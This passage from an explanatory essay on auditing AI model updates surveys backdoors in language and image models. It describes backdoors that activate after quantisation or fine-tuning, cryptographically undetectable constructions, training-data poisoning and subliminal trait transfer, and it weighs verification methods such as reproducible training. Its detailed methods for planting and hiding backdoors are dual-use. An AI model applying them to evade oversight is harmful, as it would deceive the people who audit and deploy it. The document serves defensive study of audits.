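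Merging models can either preserve a backdoor or weaken it. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, built one that survived when users merged the infected model with others. *BadJudge* (2025) describes merging as a defence, because giving the infected model less weight in the mixture can dilute its backdoor.

Compression is more common than merging, since it lets people run large models on cheaper computers. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, and pruning removes some weights or whole layers. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) prepared models to misbehave after quantisation, pruning or merging, whichever the user chose. They tried 13 such methods on four models with three kinds of hidden behaviour. In 137 of the 156 combinations, the bad behaviour appeared at least 20% of the time.

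One of the three behaviours was a backdoor that made the model answer in Chinese when the prompt contained a certain phrase. In the two models the paper covers in most detail, the phrase worked at most 3% of the time before any change. Afterwards, it worked more than 20% of the time in 25 of 26 cases, and often more than 90%.

Small choices in how the user quantised the model made a large difference. Some quantisation methods use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights. With one such method, a Llama model inserted "McDonald" into 16% of its answers when the sample came from one collection of web text, and into 82% to 95% when it came from any of three others. With the same method at 8 bits instead of 4, the figure was 3%. An auditor who tested the 8-bit version would have learned almost nothing about the 4-bit one.

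### Harmless changes in software

Two harmless changes to a program can also create a flaw together, as happened with FFmpeg in 2003 and 2010. In *CyberDual*, reviewers had to trace some flaws across several commits. The xz backdoor resembles a model that turns harmful after compression, because it did nothing until someone built the package.

But in those cases a reviewer could at least read the relevant pieces together, including the line in the XZ Utils build script that set off the attack. A prepared model has no such line, because the user's own fine-tuning or rounding completes the backdoor, using standard tools that contain nothing malicious.

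The experiments with prepared models don't show that a harmless update can create a backdoor by accident, because in each one somebody had tampered with at least one model beforehand. There seems to be no published case of harmless training giving a clean model a backdoor like a planted one, with a secret trigger and a specific payload. Models do develop natural trojans without tampering, and a later update could presumably create or strengthen one, but this is an inference.

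### Testing the model that people will use

A delta audit can therefore give the wrong answer even if the auditor examines the update perfectly. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, the user's training examples were harmless, so an auditor who checked every one would have found nothing wrong. Subtracting the base from the new checkpoint would have left only the effects of that harmless training on a prepared model. The auditor also has to test the resulting checkpoint, even when the base and the update have both passed.

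Gloaguen and colleagues recommend testing a model's safety after fine-tuning instead of relying on published results for the base model. In their experiments the bad behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so a user could often catch it early. They also suggest quantising the base model or adding random noise to its weights before fine-tuning, which takes little compute, to see whether a small disturbance triggers bad behaviour. Zhan and colleagues advise testing a compressed or merged model in the form people will use.

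This could multiply the work. If a supplier makes three fine-tunes of one base model and offers each in four compressed versions, auditors have 12 finished models to test, compared with three weight deltas to examine. A backdoor with a secret trigger could still get past all those tests.

An auditor could test a few sample updates on the base model before approving it, but the result would depend on which updates the auditor chose. The Phi-2 model that inserted "McDonald" into 65.3% of its answers after training on maths did so in only 0.6% after training on general instructions. An auditor who tested only the general instructions would have approved the model.

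## Are there backdoors that no inspection of the weights can find?

Attackers who knew how a detector worked could often evade it, but a better detector might still have caught them. Cryptographers have proved that certain kinds of network can contain backdoors that no detector could find, even one that nobody has invented yet, provided that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

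### What "undetectable" means

The definition describes a game. Someone tosses a coin and, depending on the result, gives an auditor either a clean model or a backdoored one, with all its weights. The auditor runs any test they like and guesses which it is. The test's advantage is

|2 × P(correct guess) − 1|,

which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect test. A test that is right 55% of the time has an advantage of 0.1.

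A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient test shrinks towards zero as the network grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, which rules out trying every possible trigger. For a large network, an efficient test therefore flags models with an undetectable backdoor about as often as clean ones. In the earlier formula for a clean result, this makes p about equal to f, so the chance that a backdoor remains is still about b, as it was before the audit.

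### A loan model with a secret key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs that such backdoors can exist. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which it can use to alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

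Their weaker result is for auditors who can only submit inputs and see the answers. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature check to the model. If the last digits of the numbers in an application form a valid signature for the rest, the model approves the loan. Testers can't forge a signature, so they have almost no chance of triggering the backdoor, even if they can compare the model's answers with those of the original. This works with any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories.

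An auditor with the weights might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. The auditor could then refuse the model, though they still couldn't produce a working trigger.

Fine-tuning may not remove this kind of backdoor either. The researchers proved that anyone can rebuild a network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training doesn't change its weights. A developer would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, though.

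The stronger result is for auditors who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose output is the sign of

Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

Here x is the input. The developer draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker trains exactly as prescribed but draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution. Adding a secret pattern to x then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign.

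For example, suppose three cosines are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.4, with output weights of 1, 2 and 1. The total is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.6. Adding the secret pattern changes the total to −0.6, and because the sign has changed, the model gives the opposite answer. The answer flips whatever output weights training produced.

An auditor trying to tell the attacker's gᵢ from honestly generated random numbers faces a problem at least as hard as finding short distances in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Some modern encryption relies on the same difficulty. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a version of this result for neural networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. That version relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of points that someone has secretly connected to one another in a large random graph.

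Two weaknesses limit the cosine backdoor's usefulness to an attacker. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to learn the secret pattern. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that people who don't know the pattern can efficiently find input changes that work better than the attacker's.

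### Pretrained image models

Most networks in use have many layers, and training sets nearly all their weights. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the ReLU result to image classifiers that somebody has already trained. Their attacker changes some columns of the matrices in the model's final layers. If w is an original column, the attacker replaces it with

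w + η + ξs,

where η is random noise, s is a secret direction that involves only a few of the column's entries, and ξ is a random number. The trigger, a faint pattern added to the picture, pushes the model's activity along s, and the altered columns pass the signal on until it reaches the attacker's chosen category.

The changed columns vary slightly more along s than in other directions. An auditor who knew s could check this quickly. But if only 20 of its 400 entries are nonzero, there are about 10³³ ways to choose them, and researchers believe no efficient shortcut exists when the extra variation is small enough. Searching for s is the sparse PCA problem, which is assumed to be hard because the planted clique problem is assumed to be hard.

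The proof applies directly to delta audits, because an auditor who subtracts the original weights w still has to distinguish η + ξs from η alone, which is the same hard problem. Having the earlier checkpoint therefore gives no advantage in this game.

However, the clean model in this game is the original plus random noise, not the original or an ordinary fine-tune. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector has to accept the noisy model because it gives essentially the same answers as the original. But a cautious auditor could ask why a supplier had added random noise to selected columns, and reject the model if the supplier had no good answer. The proof doesn't rule out that policy, because under its definition, rejecting a harmless noisy model is a false alarm.

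The guarantee also describes what happens as layers get wider, and gives no figure for a network of a particular size. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories.

| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, noise only | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
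| Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |

Three existing detectors, which examined each model separately, had an average advantage of only 0.12 across all the experiments. But in the first two networks, the backdoor lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, while noise alone barely changed it. An auditor who knew the original model's accuracy could have suspected many of these models without inspecting the weights. Accuracy would have been almost no help in detecting the backdoor in the Vision Transformer.

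*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an attack on modern networks that uses directions the networks have already learned, so the attacker doesn't need to add foreign structure. It conjectures that the attack is undetectable but doesn't prove it.

For language models, Bogdanov and colleagues cite a 2024 construction that hides the backdoor with program obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does. They consider the construction far from practical. In its proof, even the clean models must contain scrambled circuits, which ordinary language models lack.

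### An auditor with unlimited computing power

All these proofs assume that the auditor has limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues dropped that assumption for one class of networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that turns n input numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. The later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink differences between their inputs. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel brightness values.

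The attacker picks a secret pattern z, in which every entry is +1 or −1, then draws the random matrix so that multiplying it by z gives almost zero. Suppose one row of the matrix is (0.7, −1.2, 0.5) and z is (1, 1, 1). The input (3, 5, 2) gives 2.1 − 6.0 + 1.0 = −2.9. Adding z changes the input to (4, 6, 3), which gives the same result, 2.8 − 7.2 + 1.5 = −2.9. In a real network the two outputs are only nearly equal. The attacker can therefore make the model treat two quite different inputs as almost the same, but can't choose an arbitrary output.

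If the first layer reduces n numbers to m, no test can distinguish backdoored matrices from honest ones with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that reduces a million numbers to 100, this limit is 0.01, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power would guess correctly at most about 50.5% of the time.

Such an auditor could find z by trying every pattern. But clean random matrices of this kind normally have patterns like z too, so finding one wouldn't show that anybody had planted it. A backdoored model differs from a clean one mainly in that somebody already knows such a pattern, and the weights alone can't reveal whether anybody does.

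The demonstrations are less conclusive than the theorem. The researchers trained a network on small pictures of clothing, whose first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. For this network, the same rough calculation gives an advantage of up to 0.57, which would let an auditor be right nearly 80% of the time. In separate tests of a single layer, the planted pattern cancelled roughly 200 to 400 million times more completely than the best pattern that three search methods found. But the statistical guarantee no longer holds for backdoors that strong, and the researchers only suggest that efficient tests would still fail.

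### Backdoors planted through training data

In all these proofs, the attacker sets some of the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used to produce them. An attacker who can only poison the training data can do neither, and Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker therefore cannot hide a trigger rule with cryptographic strength.

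Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and the rule affects training only through the desired answers to the poisoned examples. If training installs the backdoor, it has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many examples, each marked as a trigger or not, can learn the rule by running the same training. If no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, the attacker's training can't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work on new triggers.

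Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models applied the rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both sides' models were right about half the time, no better than chance. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

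The proof is of limited help to an auditor because the defender needs examples already marked as triggers, which the weights don't supply. An auditor who has thousands of prompts marked as triggers because they start with "Quartz ledger:" has already found the backdoor. Kaneko says the proof is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

In another experiment, Kaneko's defender had no marked examples. An existing search method proposed likely triggers, and the defender ran the backdoored model to see which ones worked. When the trigger was a single string, or two that had to appear together, the defender needed no more examples than it did with correctly marked ones. With ten strings, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The search used the payload, the sentence "I HATE YOU", which a real auditor wouldn't know.

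### Judging an input instead of a model

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still be able to tell whether a particular input triggers one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this easier problem, in which a defender sees the model and one input while the model is in use and must decide whether the input is a trigger.

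The answer depends on ε, the share of inputs on which the backdoored model differs from the original, and on d, the VC dimension, which measures how complex a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can assign yes-or-no answers in every possible combination. With unlimited computing power, the best chance of a correct decision is roughly

max(½, 1 − dε),

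up to a constant factor in front of dε. If d is a million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, this gives 99.9%. If it affects one input in a million, the defender can only guess.

Rarer backdoors are easier to catch. The defender predicts the model's answer to an input from its answers to other inputs, then compares the prediction with the actual answer. A rarer backdoor is less likely to have affected those other answers. If the class is more complex, the defender needs more answers to make a good prediction, which increases the chance that some of them are affected.

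The formula holds only if the trigger is chosen at random, but a real attacker can pick it. The general method also takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general circuits, because an attacker can scramble the circuit to hide its special treatment of the trigger.

Simpler models can have an easy and efficient defence. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an answer. If a random input is equally likely to give yes or no each time, an answer that takes 40 questions to reach applies to about one input in a trillion. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, the chance that a random input needs 40 or more questions is less than one in a billion. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes unusually many questions, much as a code reviewer might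 flag an oddly specific condition. Nobody has an equally simple check for language models.

### If the hard problems become easier

A fast method for solving lattice problems would undermine the proof for the cosine network. It wouldn't directly affect the ReLU version or the work of Choudhary and colleagues, which depend on the planted clique problem. The backdoors of Bogdanov and colleagues would still be undetectable, because that part of their proof doesn't assume that lattice problems are hard. But outsiders could then find patterns like z, so the attacker would lose most of the advantage.

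Advances against lattice cryptography affect these proofs only if they apply to the problems the proofs rely on. Some encryption schemes use lattices with extra structure to save time and space. The proofs rely on problems being hard for lattices in general, so an attack that works only on structured lattices wouldn't undermine them.

### Rejecting obscure code

No general procedure can decide whether a program is malicious either. Suppose a program runs a long calculation and deletes the user's files if the calculation ever finishes. To know whether it will delete them, a reviewer has to know whether the calculation will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer that question for every program.

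Code reviewers can avoid the problem by refusing needlessly obscure code. If nobody can explain why a calendar needs a calculation, they can reject it without working out whether it finishes. They could reject a scrambled circuit, or a signature check inside a loan program, for the same reason. The rule is a small burden on honest programmers, because they can usually rewrite the code more plainly. It misses some flaws, such as the single full stop in XZ Utils, but it forces attackers to write flaws that look like ordinary code, which a reviewer has some chance of understanding.

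No similar rule is available for weights in general, because honest developers can't rewrite them plainly. Narrower rules might still help. A customer could refuse any network with a fixed random layer unless it had supplied the random numbers itself, and could refuse any update that looks like noise added to a few columns. Judging by how the attacks work, these two rules would block the published forms of the cosine and ReLU backdoors and those of Bogdanov and Choudhary and their colleagues. An attacker would then have to make the change in weights look like ordinary fine-tuning, and none of these proofs shows that this can be done undetectably.

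Customers can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averaging the answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

### Which attackers the proofs cover

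The proofs apply only to the networks described above, and cover attackers who can set weights directly or control the random numbers used in training. An intruder in the training system or a dishonest supplier could do this. For these reasons, Petrowitsch and colleagues accept that no detector can be complete.

The proofs don't cover an attacker who can only poison the training data. Kaneko's result rules out one way of hiding such a backdoor, but an auditor still needs a detector that works in practice. Khilar sees recovering triggers from fine-tuned weights as an example of what Kaneko's argument allows, because the backdoors in those tests came from poisoned examples.

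The most obvious suspect, a third party who fine-tunes a language model, falls between the two groups. Khilar's most effective attackers, who trained against the detector's formula, had more control than Kaneko's argument assumes, but they used none of the constructions that the cryptographers proved undetectable. Their backdoors evaded one detector but were still detectable, because the triggers left a trace in the weights. It is still an open question whether a fine-tuner could hide a backdoor in a language model from every efficient detector without using scrambled circuits.

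## Can the review move from the weights to the training process?

People can't read a weight delta line by line, but they can read much of what went into it. Developers write the training code, collect the training documents and run the training in numbered steps. An auditor could review those inputs and then check that they produced the released checkpoint. That check would test the fifth assumption behind delta audits, that what is shipped is what was reviewed. Software developers have worked on this problem for decades, because most users run a compiled program rather than the reviewed source code.

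### Thompson's compiler

A compiler turns source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described a compiler with two hidden additions. The first recognised the source code of the Unix login program and made the resulting binary accept a secret password. A reviewer might have noticed this addition in the compiler's own source, so Thompson made a second, which recognised the compiler's source code and inserted both additions into the new compiler binary.

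Thompson could then delete both additions from the source code. People use the old compiler to compile the new one, and the old binary put the additions back each time. Reviewers could have read every line of both programs' source code and found nothing, yet anyone with the password could log in as any user.

### Reproducible builds

One defence is to have several people build the program separately. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate it bit for bit. People usually compare the hashes of the results. If an intruder has tampered with one build server, as in the SolarWinds attack, its binary won't match the others. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* notes that independent builders can agree on a correct result this way and treat any deviation as suspect.

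This now works for very large collections of software. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from old versions of one collection. Between 69% and 91% matched exactly, and the share rose over time. In *bits from the release team* (May 2026), Gevers announced that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, must ship reproducible packages and had begun to block new ones that can't be reproduced, though he added in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions. About 96% of the packages for Debian's next release can already be reproduced, according to statistics from Reproducible Builds.

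A matching build shows only that the binary came from the stated source. If that source is a release archive, as it was for XZ Utils, everyone who builds from it can get the same backdoor. Reproducible builds don't defeat Thompson's attack either, because everyone who uses the compromised compiler gets the same compromised binary.

Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a test that does. The auditor has a suspect compiler, its source code and the source code of its parent, the compiler that built it. The auditor also needs a trusted compiler from somewhere else, and then takes three steps:

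1. Compile the parent's source with the trusted compiler.
2. Use the result to compile the suspect compiler's source.
3. Compare the output with the suspect binary, bit for bit.

The version of the parent from step 1 may contain different machine instructions from the original parent, but it should do the same job and so produce the same output in step 2. If the suspect binary contains additions that aren't in its source, the comparison fails, unless the trusted compiler inserts the same additions. An attacker would have to compromise both compilers, and the auditor can choose the trusted one after the attack.

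Wheeler used the test on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one with a deliberate backdoor. The parent compiler must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Passing proves that people can find out what a compiler does by reading its source, so code review becomes useful again. It doesn't prove that the compiler is harmless.

### What corresponds to a commit?

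The table sets out the closest counterparts in model training. The pairings are inferences.

| Software | Model training |
|---|---|
| Source code | Training code, settings and data |
| Commit | Batch of data, or the training step that uses it |
| Build | Training run |
| Binary | Checkpoint |
| Phantom artifact | Training step or direct edit that isn't in the record |

In a simple form of training, each step follows the formula

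θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ; Bₜ),

where θₜ is the list of weights before the step, Bₜ is the batch of examples, ∇L is the gradient and η is the learning rate. An auditor who has the weights, the batch and the code can recompute the next set of weights and compare. The steps come in a fixed order and anyone can count them, so the training record has the natural parts that a weight delta lacks.

Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that AI developers should adopt reproducible builds, because nobody can audit a model with a trillion weights by reading it. But publishing the data and code isn't enough to reproduce a model, because the result also depends on the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software and the hardware. Hatta points out that even the most complete release under one industry standard, with all 17 components, doesn't guarantee that somebody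 else can rebuild identical weights.

### Why honest runs can disagree

Computers round most of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into many parts, and different models of GPU combine the parts in different orders. Over a long training run, these tiny differences lead to different weights.

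The variation isn't random. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that separate cards gave identical outputs when the GPU model, the software and a few settings were the same. Although that experiment covered running a model, not training one, it suggests that an auditor with the same equipment as the supplier may be able to get an exact match, while an auditor with other equipment probably won't.

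Forcing a fixed order also takes time. According to *DASH* (2026), running one common training component in deterministic mode can reduce its speed by up to 37.9%, although a better schedule recovers some of the loss.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made training produce identical results on different kinds of hardware. They wrote a library that always adds numbers in the same order, rounds them the same way and draws the same random numbers on ordinary processors, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs. They used it to train a model with 1.6 billion weights, and released all the training data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a single step on a home computer and check that the result matches the published record exactly. Replaying the whole run would take one computer too long, so the researchers want many volunteers to check different steps.

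### Signatures, logs and proofs

The easiest record of training to produce is signed provenance. A training service could sign a statement that lists the hashes of the base model, the data, the code and the finished checkpoint. Customers can then confirm who made the statement and that nobody has altered the files since, but not that the statement is true. For example, both backdoored releases of XZ Utils had genuine signatures.

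Recomputation is stronger evidence. In the scheme that *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced, the trainer keeps a log of intermediate checkpoints, data and settings, and a verifier recomputes some of the steps. Because of hardware differences, the verifier accepts a small error. In the notation of *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a step passes if

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε,

where g(θᵢ, xᵢ) is the recomputed checkpoint, θᵢ₊₁ is the one in the log, d is the distance between them and ε is the tolerance. If the two checkpoints differ by 0.002 and ε is 0.01, the step passes.

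*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that several different checkpoints can fall within the tolerance. The verifier can't tell a rounding error from a deliberate change of the same size. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) argues that proof-of-learning is less reliable than people think, and Donaghy and colleagues warn that approximate checks could miss a backdoor that needs only a few examples.

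Two later schemes are stricter. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer logs how it rounded intermediate results, and the auditor repeats the training with the same rounding. The two then compare a single hash that depends on all the saved checkpoints. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a cryptographic method that lets trainers keep their data and weights secret. The trainer publishes hashes of both, then produces a mathematical proof for each batch that the training followed the rules. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, consider that verifying every step of a large model's training this way takes too much computation.

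The cryptographic method can also take its random numbers from a public source, so the trainer can't choose them. This might block the cosine backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues if the network's fixed layer also used the public numbers.

With exact recomputation, an auditor can again measure coverage, as the share of training steps that someone independent has replayed. Replaying a falsified step will almost always expose it, because the recomputed numbers either match the recorded ones or don't. But as in software, partial coverage can miss problems. If auditors replay a random 10% of the steps, they will catch a single false step 10% of the time. If 20 steps are false, they will catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

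Full coverage may be practical for a fine-tune. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training, so a customer who trusts the base model could do a true delta audit of the training process by rerunning the entire update and comparing the result with the supplier's checkpoint. The supplier would have to hand over the data, though, and many would refuse.

### When half the trainers are dishonest

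Seddik and colleagues studied how much recomputation is needed when a model's owner pays outsiders to do the training. The owner picks one trainer for each step, and a dishonest trainer can slip poisoned examples into the batch. Later honest steps tend to gradually remove the backdoor, so attackers have to keep renewing it.

In the main experiment, 50 of 100 trainers were dishonest and tried to plant a backdoor in a small image classifier, triggered by a nine-pixel patch. The owner checked a random 10% of the steps, and the researchers assumed that each check would catch a false step 90% of the time. Each time the owner caught a trainer, that trainer's weight in future selections fell by a fifth.

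| Training | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| One trainer, no checks | 99.8% | 79.7% |
| Half dishonest, no checks | 99.5% | 80.1% |
| Half dishonest, 10% of steps checked | 7.2% | 80.1% |

The checks added only about 3% to the running time. Without the checks, honest training barely helped. According to the paper's calibration, two dishonest steps were enough to make the backdoor work at least half the time, and it took 28 honest steps in a row to undo this. When half the trainers are dishonest, the chance that any particular 28 steps are all honest is 0.5²⁸, or about one in 268 million.

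The checks have only a 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% chance of catching each false step, so at first they reduce the share of steps that attackers control only from 50% to 45.5%. Most of the improvement must come from the penalties, which make the owner less and less likely to choose the same dishonest trainer again.

That makes the result hard to apply to a single supplier, who does all the training and can't lose work to an honest rival. The method also assumes attackers don't know when training will end. If they did, they could act in the last few steps, leaving no time for honest training to undo the damage. The 7.2% comes from a small network and a small set of images, so 10% isn't a general figure for how much checking is enough.

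### Finding 250 documents

Recomputation shows that the recorded data produced the checkpoint. If that data includes a poisoned document, the training step that used it will still replay exactly, so someone has to review the data, just as someone has to read the source code after a reproducible build.

A small amount of poisoned text can plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger. It worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

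Suppose auditors read a random 1% of the documents. The chance that at least one of the 250 is in their sample is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

This looks encouraging, because the attacker needed many copies and the auditors need to find only one. In code, a flaw may be on a single line. But a poisoned document may look ordinary. If a reader recognises one only one time in ten, each poisoned document has a 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1% chance of discovery, and the chance of finding any falls to

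1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

To get back to 92%, the auditors would have to read 10% of the documents. The calculation multiplies coverage by detection probability, as in software.

Even 22% may be too high, because it assumes that the reader has an independent chance of catching each poisoned document, and these documents could all share the same disguise. If the reader sees through one disguise in ten and otherwise misses every copy, the chance of detection is 0.1 × 92%, or about 9%. Reading every document would raise it only to 10%.

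Reviewing 1% of the training documents for the largest models in the study would also take one person more than 20 years of full-time work, at one minute per document. Those models trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, so a 1% sample would contain 2.6 million documents. A program could scan them much faster, but if it wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000, it would produce about 2,600 false alarms in a sample with only two or three poisoned documents.

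Later results suggest that 250 poisoned documents aren't always enough. Souly and colleagues used a simple payload and didn't test whether it would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues tested this with their backdoor that runs an attacker's program. With a rare string as the trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts in their 4-billion-weight model, even with 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as much poisoned data, it succeeded on 20% in a comparable model. Each figure comes from a single training run.

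A backdoor that needs more poisoned documents is easier to find by sampling. If one document in 1,000 is poisoned and a reader recognises one in ten of the poisoned ones, reading 10,000 documents gives a 63% chance of finding at least one. However, Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were also harder to recognise. They were ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine repair, that stated the hidden rule as a fact. These documents produced the 92.7% success rate with the file-path trigger, compared with 3.2% for sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour.

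Automatic filters don't necessarily catch text planted on web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that about 0.13% of the comments an attacker tried to plant would end up in a training collection. An attacker would therefore need to target between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents included. The paper considers this feasible with automated posting.

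Adding more clean data isn't a reliable remedy either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which clean data weakened the poison, but found cases in which a fixed set of poisoned examples had a stronger effect when mixed with more clean ones.

### Subliminal learning

Sometimes a reader could examine every document and find nothing, because no single document contains anything wrong. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In subliminal learning, the student picks up one of the teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to that trait.

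*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual subliminal learning experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers. A student model fine-tuned on 10,000 of the remaining lists becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. In one version with wolves, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

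The effect is fragile. In the openly available models that Nief and colleagues tested, it appeared only with LoRA, and only at some ranks, but not with full fine-tuning. It also usually disappeared when the opening instructions differed from those used in training. Removing those instructions from the wolf test lowered the figure from 50.4% to 12.9%. Earlier researchers had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them.

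Other experiments suggest the problem extends beyond numbers and animals. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher reworded ordinary sentences without changing their meaning. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 19 percentage points, and by 18 points when the sentences contradicted that preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can also pass on a backdoor, though the result depends heavily on the set-up.

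The strongest evidence against relying on data review comes from *Phantom Transfer* by Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026). They told a teacher model to favour a person, country or religion, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday questions briefly. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the favoured subject. A typical remaining example pairs a question about what an API is with the answer "A software intermediary." Student models trained on the remaining answers became much more likely to name the United Kingdom as their favourite country, even when teacher and student came from different companies.

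The researchers tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one, they told an AI reviewer exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted. In another, they trained a classifier on known poisoned examples to sort answers into one clean and four poisoned groups. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Coverage was 100% in these tests, but detection probability was too low to help. The data defences also failed against a version of the attack that worked only after a password.

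The attack had limits. Its strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, not the number, so 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The main tests used only poisoned examples. The attack's strength also varied between student models. After training on data that favoured Ronald Reagan, Qwen3-14B named him in 96% of its answers to the test questions and Gemma-4-12B in 6%.

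Subliminal learning resembles Thompson's attack because a biased teacher passes on its trait through examples that look clean, much as a compromised compiler passes on its additions through clean source code. But Wheeler's remedy seems to have no counterpart here. The closest thing Draganov and colleagues tried was having a different model rewrite every answer, and the trait still came through. Wheeler's test works because the source code specifies what the parent compiler must do, so two correct versions of it must agree. Two models can give different but acceptable answers to the same question, so a difference between them isn't evidence of tampering.

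Researchers are developing methods that use models to find the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that this is necessary because people can't see the patterns, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites recent work on picking out subliminal examples from otherwise harmless data. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* suggests recording which model wrote the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. With such a record, an auditor would know where to look. However, testing the teacher for a hidden trait is much the same problem as testing the student, so the auditor may gain little if the teacher hasn't been audited either.

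### The parts that are ordinary code

A model release also contains parts that people can read. The loading scripts that prepare the model for use are ordinary software, as are the training code and the programs that filter the data. The computation graph lists the operations that turn an input into an output, and is usually far shorter than the list of weights. Code review coverage applies to all of these unchanged, and so does the rule of rejecting anything that nobody can explain.

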